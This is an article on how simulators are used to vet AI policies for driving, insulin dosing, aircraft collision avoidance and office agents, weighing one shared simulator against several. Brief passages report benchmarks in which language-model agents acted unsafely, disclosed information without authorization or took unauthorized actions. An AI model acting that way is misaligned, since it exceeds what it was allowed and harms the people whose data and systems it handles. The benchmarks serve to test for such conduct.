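# Standardization versus diversity in simulators used to vet AI policies

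## How a simulator is used to vet an AI policy

In research on AI and control, a policy is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. Driverless cars, insulin pumps that set their own dose, and language models that work through a company's email all follow policies. Before deploying such a system, the people responsible for it want evidence of how it will behave. Much of that evidence comes from simulators, which are programs that compute what would happen if the policy acted in a given situation, including how other people and machines would respond. Vetting a policy means testing it in this way and then deciding whether to approve it for use.

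Developers test in simulators mainly because the events that matter are rare. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so showing on real roads that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver might take hundreds of millions of miles, and the developer would have to start again after a large software update. If everyone tests in the same simulator, the results are comparable and each developer pays less, but any error in the simulator affects every approved policy. How serious these shared errors are depends on how the vetting works.

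### From candidate to verdict

The tester takes a candidate policy and a set of scenarios, each made up of a starting state of the world and the events that follow. The simulator gives the policy its observations, the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and the loop repeats until the scenario ends. A scoring rule scores each run with a number. The tester combines these scores and compares the result with a threshold to decide whether the policy passes.

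*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for driving. In a cut-in, for example, another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The scenario is fixed by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed when the other driver starts to move over. The researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset to learn which combinations occur, and graded them by how hard the car behind would have to brake. They dropped the trivial and hopeless cases and sampled the rest, most densely where the braking is hardest. Each run scores 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A car that never crashes in the sampled cases is judged competent at handling cut-ins, at a stated level of confidence. That confidence rests on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones.

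*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test track at the University of Michigan. The study ran each case three times and counted any collision as a failure. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases but only 6 of the 14 competencies, and it collided in 79% of cases where pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk. In a second test, the car drove whole trips in traffic where dangerous manoeuvres were far more common than in real life. To correct for this, the study weighted each run by how likely it would be in ordinary traffic, so a run made a hundred times more frequent counted as a hundredth of a run. The estimated crash rate was about 3 per thousand miles, a thousand times the human rate.

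For a policy that doses insulin, the main part of the scenario is a virtual patient. The UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for this purpose, represents a person with type 1 diabetes using differential equations for processes such as gut absorption, insulin action and the body's own glucose production. Each virtual patient is a fixed set of parameters, so a researcher can test several treatments on the same patient under identical conditions. *Pre-Ramadan time-below-range stratifies the simulated pump basal-rate dose–response during Ramadan fasting* compares five dosing policies this way, from 100% down to 60% of the usual background insulin rate, on the same 30 patients.

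Policies that learn from data go through the same loop. The policy in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* takes current glucose, the insulin infusion rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrates as inputs. Policies are usually scored on the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL and the share it spends below 70, and whoever sets the threshold decides which scores are good enough. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, every virtual patient spent more than 76% of ten simulated days in range, and the median time below range was 0.75%.

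*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents in a simulated office. The agents had a real command line and browser, local copies of a file-sharing service, a code repository and an issue tracker, and coworkers played by language models, some with bad intentions. Across 356 tasks, a script checked the final state of the files and websites for damage, and a second language model judged the transcript. For seven models from 2025, this judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which the agent reached the hazard. In roughly 35% to 49% of tasks the agent never reached it, often because it could not log in or navigate a website. Those runs are not evidence of safety, and counting them as passes would make less capable agents look safer.

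### The layers of a simulator

A simulator has at least five layers, and a tester can change one without changing the others.

| Layer | Driving | Insulin dosing | Workplace agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Motion of vehicles | Glucose and insulin equations | The software the agent operates |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, positioning | Glucose monitor and its errors | Text of files, pages and messages |
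| Other agents | Drivers, pedestrians | The patient, as someone who eats | Colleagues, customers |
| Scenarios | Gap and speed at the cut-in | Choice of patient and meals | Task, files, instructions |
| Scoring | Collision or none | Time in range, time below | Final-state check, model judge |

The sensor layer can be separated fairly cleanly from the dynamics. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* describes a version of the diabetes simulator adapted to give a reading every minute, as a real monitor does. Its glucose curves stayed within a few hundredths of a mmol/l of the original's. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a later release of the simulator added a model of the sensor's errors.

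Changing the other characters in a simulation can reverse the verdict on a policy. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) held 210 office tasks fixed and varied only the simulated boss, the simulated peers and the agent's stored memories. The six models tested disclosed information without authorization in 16.5% of cases when none of the three factors pushed toward bad behaviour, 60.1% when two did, and 50.3% when all three did. A tester with a limit of 20% would approve the models under the first condition and reject them under the other two.

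Scenarios also matter, though their effect is harder to isolate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier round of the Michigan tests, in which Autoware crashed in 14 of 46 cut-in cases and so failed the skill it passed in 2026. Autoware scored 6 out of 14 in both rounds, but the six were not the same. The set of cases changed between rounds, which may or may not explain the difference.

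Safety results also depend on how runs are scored. On the same OpenAgentSafety runs, the judge rated GPT-4o unsafe in 66% of tasks and the script in 33%. Part of the gap is legitimate, since the judge also counts failed attempts. But in 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model, the script detected real damage in runs the judge had rated safe. A high score for completing the task can't replace either safety check. Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in *APEX-Harm*, and the one with the highest task score, 0.877 out of 1, still took unauthorized actions in 33% of runs.

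A simulator's scoring rule can rank a policy that causes a life-threatening event above one that doesn't. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* gives its learning algorithm a reward between 0 and 1 at each of 288 steps in a day. If glucose drops below 40 mg/dL, which is life-threatening, the algorithm loses 15 points and the run stops. A policy with a perfect score until such a drop at the last step would total 272, while a policy that averaged 0.9 all day without one would total 259. The study also reports clinical measures, which a regulator would want to see alongside the reward.

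The layers can fail separately, so it makes sense to check them separately. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of computer-use tasks, checks each of its two model-driven parts. Human annotators verified the simulated user's replies, and the model judge's decisions had to match human ones.

### False approval and false rejection

A false approval occurs when a policy is approved but is unsafe in the real world, and a false rejection occurs when a policy is rejected but would have been safe there. A false approval may come to light through an accident, while a false rejection usually goes undetected because the policy is never deployed.

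Even a perfect simulator can give a wrong verdict by chance. If a car crashes in one of every ten runs of a particular cut-in, three runs will all be crash-free 73% of the time. More runs reduce this risk, but they don't help with a blind spot, which is a real hazard that the simulator leaves out or represents as harmless. The policy will pass however often the tester repeats the run. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

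The Michigan simulator could be too strict or too lenient. In the cut-in test, once the other vehicle begins to move over, it holds its speed and ignores the car under test. Some real drivers would brake or pull back, so the test may fail a car that would have been fine on the road. The simulator could also be too lenient, because people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, and a simulator fitted to ordinary human traffic would not reflect this. The group compared its simulated traffic with real crash records and found that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan records. However, the method includes tuning the drivers' error rates to match crash statistics, which accounts for some of the agreement. The comparison also covers only traffic made up entirely of human drivers.

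### Proof instead of test runs

Test runs cover only a sample of what a policy might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for a guarantee that covers all of it. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the policy meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification replaces the simulator's scoring layer, and the world model replaces most of the rest. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, a standardised set of tests is at level 2 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9.

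The definition allows a single world model, a set of them, or a distribution over them, so the framework is neutral between one standard model and many. With a single model, the guarantee holds in that model. With a set, a cautious verifier would require the policy to be safe in every member, and with a distribution, each model carries a weight. In the formal version, even a single model may return several possible probability distributions for the next state, which is how the framework would handle human behaviour that nobody can predict precisely.

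A safety guarantee proved in a model is only as reliable as the model, and a footnote in the paper quantifies this. Suppose that the policy provably satisfies the specification over n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Whenever it is, the proof applies, so the policy is safe in reality with at least that probability.

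| Error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

An insulin controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the bound guarantees a 75% chance of a safe day. Raising that to 99% requires ε below about 1 in 29,000. Driving requires a much smaller ε. If a car makes ten decisions a second at 30 miles an hour, the model can be wrong at most once in 400 million steps for the bound to guarantee that the car is no more likely than a human driver to crash in an hour.

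These figures are lower bounds because they treat every model error as an accident, though a wrong model does not always cause one. They also require ε to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, and errors can depend on one another in any way, the safe figure is 1 − nε, which is slightly lower. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a related two-sided bound. The chance of reaching a goal within n steps differs between model and reality by at most n times the per-step error in the model's probabilities, which limits false rejections as well as false approvals.

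Determining ε is harder. A developer might compare the model with reality many times and calculate a statistical upper limit, much as *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does for the failure rates of an agent's tools. Supporting the insulin figure of 1 in 29,000 at 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independent comparisons with no errors. A guarantee for every situation requires more data. The certificate in *Dual-Frontier* (2026) needs fresh real samples for each pair of state and action, so a toy task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 1,000 samples per pair would take ten million samples. Low prediction error on past data is not a substitute for this testing. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without being able to predict how safety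 changes when visibility gets worse.

ε also changes when the policy changes. *Memphis* (2026) builds a simulated task from one real attempt by an AI agent to direct human workers, with the rates of setbacks taken from the transcripts. It predicts that training would move the agent into situations the real attempt never reached, and that the simulator would then need new real attempts. Writing the dynamics as checked code removes one source of error. In Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues' *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), such code stayed exact through all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model predicting step by step completed none. But the code is exact only relative to the rules its author declared, so any error in those rules recurs in every run.

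Every policy proved safe against the same simulator code is exposed to any errors in that code. If ten developers share a world model, their systems may therefore fail on the same occasions. But a field could standardize some parts of a simulator and vary others. For driving, it could agree on what counts as a collision and on a list of cut-in scenarios, while several teams model the traffic independently. For glucose control, it could keep one set of glucose equations and vary the patients, meals and sensor errors. A field could also let each developer choose a simulator, subject to common accuracy requirements.

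## What one shared simulator provides

Suppose two companies submit insulin-dosing policies, each tested in its company's own simulator. One company reports that glucose was in range 78% of the time, and the other reports 74%. A regulator can't tell whether the first policy is better or was tested on virtual patients who were easier to treat. More runs won't remove either simulator's bias. If both policies run in one simulator on the same scenarios, the two scores share much of the bias.

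### Comparing two policies on the same scenarios

Testing two policies on the same scenarios also makes the comparison more precise. Some scenarios are hard for almost any policy, and if both policies face them, that difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between their scores.

Let A and B be the average scores of two policies over N scenarios. Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of their scores from one scenario to the next, and ρ the correlation between the two scores in the same scenario. In any one scenario, the difference has variance σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB. Averaging over N independent scenarios divides this by N:

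Var(A − B) = (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / N

If each policy had its own random draw of scenarios, ρ would be zero. With equal standard deviations σ, the variance of the estimated difference between two policies is 2σ²/N without pairing and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N with it. At ρ = 0.8 the paired variance is a fifth of the unpaired one, so a fifth of the runs gives the same precision. For example, if time in range varies between virtual patients with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, estimating the difference with a standard error of half a point requires 800 patients per policy without pairing and 160 with it.

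The saving depends on ρ, which may be low for the failures that matter most. If a run scores 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and crashes are rare, ρ is roughly the share of crashes that two equally safe policies have in common. Pairing therefore halves the number of runs needed if half the scenarios in which one policy crashes also make the other crash, and saves nothing if the two policies crash in entirely different scenarios.

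Random events have to match as well. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for situations in which a new aircraft collision-avoidance system fails and an older one succeeds. The search runs both systems in identical copies of a simulator, started from the same random seed. Events in the two copies match until the systems give different advice, and can diverge after that.

Developers can already pair runs in a private simulator, but a shared one extends this to policies from different companies and years. A regulator can then rerun a policy it approved long ago beside a new candidate.

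### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes has had this shared role since 2008. According to *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017), it began largely by chance. A US study of "youth pills" in elderly people had given 204 participants without diabetes a meal with chemical tracers. The tracers showed how fast glucose entered the blood from the gut, how much the body produced and how much the tissues used. With these data, the researchers fitted a model of 18 differential equations to each participant. Glucose and insulin concentrations alone would not have been enough to build such a large model.

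To represent type 1 diabetes, the developers removed the body's own insulin secretion from the model and added insulin delivered under the skin by a pump. The resulting model had 13 differential equations and 35 parameters. Because they had no comparable tracer data from people with diabetes, they kept the variation between people that they had found in adults without diabetes and changed the averages, for example by raising glucose production at rest (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). They derived children and adolescents from the virtual adults by changing the averages again, with higher insulin sensitivity for children and lower for adolescents. They then drew 100 virtual patients at random for each of the three age groups.

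*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the rest of the system, which included error models for three glucose monitors and models of two insulin pumps. To check the virtual patients, the team compared how far a unit of insulin lowered their glucose with the range in real patients. It also reproduced glucose traces from children in clinical studies and from adults whose glucose was deliberately lowered by researchers.

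### Cheaper tests and a known route to a trial

Until 2008, regulators required animal tests before anyone could try an automated insulin system in people. The device company Medtronic had tested its system in 8 dogs and then in 10 people. On 18 January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests, and on 17 April it permitted a human trial of a dosing policy based on simulation alone. According to the University of Virginia, this cut several years of development to six months.

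Further tests take little time. *Diabetes Technology* reports that a day of automated control can be simulated in under two seconds, so all 300 virtual patients take less than ten minutes. A simulator also permits tests that nobody would run on a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated an insulin pump that jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient with very high insulin sensitivity, but took more than two hours to do so in one with very low sensitivity.

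The procedure contributed as much to regulatory clarity as the software did. Cobelli (2022), in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describes the procedure used by a research consortium funded by the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation. An investigator sent a policy to the Jaeb Center, which held a full copy of the simulator and ran the virtual trials. The answer was yes, no or revise, and a policy that passed could go into an application to the FDA for a human trial. Developers therefore knew in advance which test a policy had to pass and could keep revising it until it did. Between March 2008 and August 2014, the consortium's researchers put 140 policy versions through formal evaluation, 86 of them in 2009. These came from about 16 projects, an average of nearly nine versions each.

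Having a separate organisation run the test guards against selective reporting and mistakes in the developer's set-up, but not against errors in the glucose equations, because the Jaeb Center used the same equations.

The FDA's acceptance was also narrower than many later descriptions suggest. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that the agency had accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments, and that it would be premature to claim an FDA approval label. They added that good simulated results do not guarantee good results in patients. A false approval at this stage would send a policy into a supervised clinical trial, where doctors could stop it. The simulator also only had to be better than the animal tests it replaced. Viceconti and colleagues argue that an animal is a model too, and is not more accurate just because it is alive. The case for acceptance was strong by that standard,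 but it would not carry over to a simulator used as the final test before public use.

The simulator later contributed to a decision closer to ordinary use. In 2016 the FDA allowed people to dose insulin from the readings of Dexcom's G5 monitor without a confirming finger-prick test. The danger was rare, large sensor errors, and a clinical trial big enough to include them was nearly impossible. Cobelli describes a simulated trial with 40,000 virtual cases, which combined 200 physiologies with 100 patterns of behaviour, each with normal and with impaired awareness of low glucose. Preliminary results in adults, reported by Viceconti and colleagues, suggested that dosing from the monitor was no worse than dosing from finger-prick tests, and time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell.

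### Revisions and omissions

Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that patients in trials of automated insulin delivery had low glucose much more often than the 2008 virtual patients did. This was a serious error in a tool meant to screen out dangerous dosing, because it made approval of unsafe dosing more likely. The developers revised the model twice in the following decade.

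| Version | Main changes | Stated range of use |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | First accepted version | One meal |
| 2013 | Insulin acts more strongly at low glucose; glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, added; implausible virtual patients removed | One meal |
| 2018 | Insulin sensitivity varies over the day; early-morning glucose rise, newer insulins and new sensor errors added | One day |

In the first two versions of the UVA/Padova simulator, a patient responded the same way to a given meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Users could simulate several meals in a row, but Dalla Man and colleagues warned that the results would not be realistic. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added the daily variation in *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018).

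The comparisons with clinical data are encouraging but limited. The 2013 version described 96 after-meal glucose profiles from 24 patients well. A later comparison used 141 daily traces from 47 patients at six centres and a model in which insulin sensitivity varied over the day. But the researchers fed each patient's measured insulin levels into the model and fitted its parameters to that patient's data, so a good match shows that the equations can describe a real person's day, which is easier than predicting it. Members of the Virginia and Padova groups also did much of this checking themselves.

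The UVA/Padova simulator still did not model exercise, so *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* used the OHSU simulator. Resalat and colleagues (2019) presented that simulator in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. It includes physical activity and uses a different glucose model. Its validation is no stronger than UVA/Padova's, because its developers generated the virtual patients from data on 20 real patients and then checked them against virtual twins of the same 20. But a policy that gives too much insulin around exercise could fail in the OHSU simulator and pass in UVA/Padova.

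### Learned policies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the UVA/Padova simulator to develop and evaluate most insulin-dosing policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, according to *GUIDE* (2026). The proprietary version accepts only policies built as a block in Matlab's Simulink software. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* cites this restriction as its reason for using an open-source Python version. The Python version in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* has 30 virtual patients, compared with 300 in the full simulator.

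Even so, results from different papers can't be compared directly, because the patients and test procedures differ. The hybrid-control study tested on 10 adults and 10 children. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* trained its policies on 18 of 30 patients, validated them on 6 and tested them on the other 6. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) simulated adults for 44 consecutive days, scored the last 14 and compared its policy with three standard ones. Comparisons within each study are fair, but sharing the glucose equations gives only part of the benefit if researchers all choose their own scenarios.

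Six test patients is also a very small sample. With the standard deviation of 10 points and the ρ of 0.8 assumed above, the difference between two policies would have a standard error of 2.6 points, however many days each patient's simulation ran. With 300 patients, it would be under 0.4 points. A run of 44 days is also far longer than the single day the 2018 version was meant for.

Some groups extend the common model instead. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the UVA/Padova family of models and adds type 2 diabetes and patients who may not follow the policy's advice. However, scores from the extended simulator are no longer comparable with those from the standard version.

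### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation had an even stronger reason to share its models. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions between jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. At 75 million flight hours a year, that is one collision every eight or nine years, which is too few for anyone to tell from accident records which of two avoidance systems is safer.

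The older system, TCAS, applies hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the situation in a table that gives a penalty for each possible instruction, and picks the instruction with the lowest penalty. The table is a policy produced by optimisation. Its designers computed it by working backwards from the moment of collision, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerts and changes of instruction.

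To test such a policy, researchers need realistic encounters. For the models updated before ACAS X, they extracted close encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They then fitted two linked statistical models, one for the aircraft's starting positions and speeds and one for how these change from moment to moment. The models generate the two aircraft's tracks together when air traffic controllers are directing both, because an instruction to one often comes with an instruction to the other. They generate the tracks separately for aircraft flying by sight. Many of these models are public, and *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes the encounter sets it used as generally accepted standards for measuring performance.

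Studies at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran both systems on three such sets. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reports how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other:

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | TCAS, near-collisions per 10,000 | ACAS X, near-collisions per 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
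| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In September 2018 RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard.

The stress-testing study was a partial cross-check. It tested both systems, which the Federal Aviation Administration supplied as finished software with identical inputs and outputs, in a simulator that searches for likely failures instead of sampling encounters at random. In tests of an ACAS X prototype, the search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first alert.

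However, the starting positions and how the pilots intended to fly came from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model. Mykel Kochenderfer had worked on both that model and the method for stress-testing two systems side by side. The simulated pilots always obeyed, responding to a first alert after five seconds. TCAS's rules assume the same delay, but real pilots don't always comply. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. Flight tests therefore remained essential, as Katz and colleagues stress.

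ACAS X was optimised and tested in different models, a safeguard that many learned insulin policies lack. Its designers optimised the table in a simple model, where the other aircraft accelerates at random, and then tested it on encounters fitted to radar data, so the test could reveal errors in the simple model. A policy trained and tested in UVA/Padova faces the same glucose equations both times, so the test would not reveal an error in those equations.

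### When rankings survive a wrong simulator

A precise comparison can be useful even if the simulator is wrong, because many simulator errors affect all policies about equally. A policy's simulated score is the sum of its real score, an error c that is the same for every policy, and an error e that is specific to that policy. Subtracting one policy's score from another's cancels c, so the better policy scores higher as long as the difference in e does not outweigh the real difference between the two.

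The ACAS X results fit this. The near-collision rate for TCAS was almost 190 times higher on SA01 than on LLCEM, so at most one of those figures can be close to the rate in any given airspace. Yet ACAS X did better than TCAS on all three encounter sets. Its advantage ranged from 17% to 54%, so the results support ranking it above TCAS, but not a specific margin. They also only address errors in the mix of encounters, and a wrong assumption about pilots could affect all three sets.

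It sometimes helps to ask which system such an error favors. Frequent unnecessary alerts can make pilots trust a system less, and ACAS X roughly halved the number of alerts. If distrustful pilots obey less often, a simulator in which every pilot obeys understates the advantage of ACAS X, and correcting the error would not change the ranking.

Kovatchev and colleagues used the diabetes simulator to compare two insulin-dosing policies on one virtual patient over three identical days. One policy reacted to glucose readings, while the other predicted glucose and dosed ahead of announced meals. The reactive policy tended to give too much insulin and cause low glucose a few hours after eating, as a similar policy had already done in real patients. The 2008 version of the simulator therefore reproduced a known weakness, even though it underestimated how often low glucose occurs. This was a single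 illustration, and the researchers acknowledged that the reactive policy might have done better with different settings.

A simulator can rank policies in the wrong order when its errors affect one policy more than another. Suppose driving policy A crashes in 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins on dry roads and 20 of every 1,000 on wet roads, while policy B crashes in 2 and 10. A simulator without rain ranks A first, but B is safer in reality if more than one in eleven cut-ins happens on wet roads. If A were safer in both conditions, simulating the wrong amount of rain could not reverse the ranking. Testers can check for this problem by reporting results separately for each type of scenario, but only for conditions the simulator includes.

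A regulator also can't tell from a ranking whether the best policy is safe enough. The regulator can address this by requiring a new policy to be no worse than a system already in use, whose real record is known. The G5 monitor was compared with finger-prick dosing in this way. For ACAS X, the existing system was TCAS, which had been in wide use since the mid-1990s. A new kind of AI system may have no such predecessor, and then the regulator has to rely on the absolute score.

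Training in the simulator weakens the argument further, because it favours policies whose specific error e happens to raise their scores. If a developer picks the top scorer from twenty equally good policies whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of e on average. That policy can then outrank a better one from a developer who never trained in that simulator.

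## How one simulator's errors spread to every policy it approves

A blind spot in a shared simulator can lead a regulator to approve several unsafe policies at once. Simulator errors also distort selection, because a developer who picks the candidate with the highest simulated score tends to pick one whose score is too high. And if there is only one simulator, no second result can contradict the first. These three problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

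### Ten policies and one missed hazard

Suppose ten developers each submit a driving policy, and all ten policies would mishandle the same real hazard, such as black ice on a bridge. Each simulator has a 10% chance of omitting the hazard, and all ten policies fail in any simulator that includes it. The regulator could test every policy in one shared simulator, test each policy in a different simulator, or require every policy to pass in all ten simulators. The figures for the last two options assume that the simulators err independently, which real ones may not.

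| | One shared simulator | A different simulator for each policy | Every policy must pass all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of false approval for a given policy | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Expected number of false approvals | 1 | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| Chance of at least one | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance of all ten | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

Giving each policy its own simulator makes ten simultaneous false approvals almost impossible. But the expected number of false approvals is still one, and the chance of at least one rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A passenger in one of these cars is no safer than before. To reduce the passenger's risk, the regulator has to require each policy to pass more than one simulator. Two independent simulators cut that risk from 10% to 1%. Each extra simulator adds testing and causes more false rejections, because it is another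 chance to reject a safe policy.

The ten policies fail together only because they all mishandle ice. If each had a 50% chance of handling it properly, a shared simulator that missed ice would approve five unsafe policies on average instead of ten. Differences between policies therefore limit the damage from a gap in a shared simulator. But policies trained in the same simulator all lack training on whatever it leaves out.

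### When failing together is worse

A shared simulator and separate simulators give the same expected number of false approvals, so the choice between them depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, the expected harm is also the same. If total harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is 10 units with the shared simulator (a 10% chance of 10 failures, which together do 100 units of harm) and 1.9 units with separate ones.

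Harm tends to grow this way when the systems back one another up or when their victims need the same emergency services. A city can replace one withdrawn taxi fleet with the others, but not if it has to withdraw all of them. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes a similar tension in banking. If the regulator cares most about avoiding many failures at once, the assets each bank prefers may not be the ones that best protect the whole system.

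Scattered failures are worse when a single failure does most of the harm. Suppose ten office agents can all access the same confidential database. After one agent leaks it, further leaks add little harm, so a 65% chance of at least one leak is much worse than a 10% chance. A shared simulator is also easier to correct. One accident can reveal what the simulator omitted, and the regulator can then retest all ten policies in the repaired version, provided the other nine haven't failed in the meantime.

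Insurers' use of shared catastrophe models is a close analogue to a shared simulator. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) reports that the European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to use certified risk models, and that a few firms came to supply nearly all the models for catastrophes. In surveys of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda, the share relying on a single model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share using three fell from 21% to zero. The researchers attribute this concentration partly to the strict requirements, although these never prescribed a particular model.

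They then simulated an insurance industry covering four regions. Each risk model underestimated catastrophes in one region and overestimated them in the other three, so all the models were equally good. The researchers replayed the same catastrophes in industries that used one, two, three or four models. Using too few models increased the risk of defaults and unpaid claims and lowered the industry's profits. Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

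Diversity between firms therefore helped even though each insurer used only one model. But the result partly reflects the researchers' assumption that different models err in different regions. Adding models would help much less if all of them underestimated the same region. A catastrophe also hits every insurer active in a region at once, whereas ten driving policies with the same fault may meet black ice on different days.

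### Choosing the best of many candidates

Simulator errors can also inflate the score of a single policy. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies for dosing insulin. Their true time in range averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The simulator adds an error to each policy's score. These errors are unrelated to the policies' quality and average zero, also with a standard deviation of 3 points. The true values and the errors are both normally distributed.

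The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 80.6%. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's 10.6-point lead is error, and its real time in range is only about 75.3%. If the regulator requires 78%, the policy will probably pass in the simulator and fall short in patients.

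More generally, if σq is the standard deviation of real quality and σe that of the error:

expected real lead = simulated lead × σq² / (σq² + σe²)

The selection was still worthwhile, because 75.3% is better than the average candidate's 70%, though the best of the 100 would have reached about 77.5%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the winner from choosing the wrong one. A developer can choose the best candidate and still report an inflated score. A regulator with a fixed threshold should worry most about inflated scores.

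Developers who have tested several policies both in the simulator and in reality can estimate how much of a lead is real. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a measure for this, the correlation between simulated and real performance. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the lead that is real, but only if the simulator's errors are unrelated to the policies' quality. In the insulin example, the correlation is 0.71, so about 50% of the lead is real. At a correlation of 0.9, the share would be 81%.

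*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several names for the effect, including the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimization bias. They train a robot's policy in n simulated worlds, with properties such as mass and friction drawn at random. Let θ stand for the policy's settings, J(θ) for its score in one random world and Ĵₙ(θ) for its average score over the n worlds. Then:

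E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[J(θ)]

The highest score in a draw of n simulated worlds is too high on average, even though the errors favour no policy in particular. This is because the truly best policy's score is right on average, and the highest score in each draw is at least as high as that policy's. Drawing more worlds reduces the bias. But the argument depends on the real world coming from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it doesn't cover a hazard that is missing from every simulated world.

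High accuracy on past data doesn't prevent this inflation either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a treatment that can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily, peaks just before 1 and then drops to zero. If the benefit peaks at 100 at a setting of 0.99, a straight line fitted to the data has a typical error of less than 6 points, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at a setting of 1, where the real benefit is zero. An optimiser using this line would choose a setting of 1. More data wouldn't help, because a straight line can't represent the drop.

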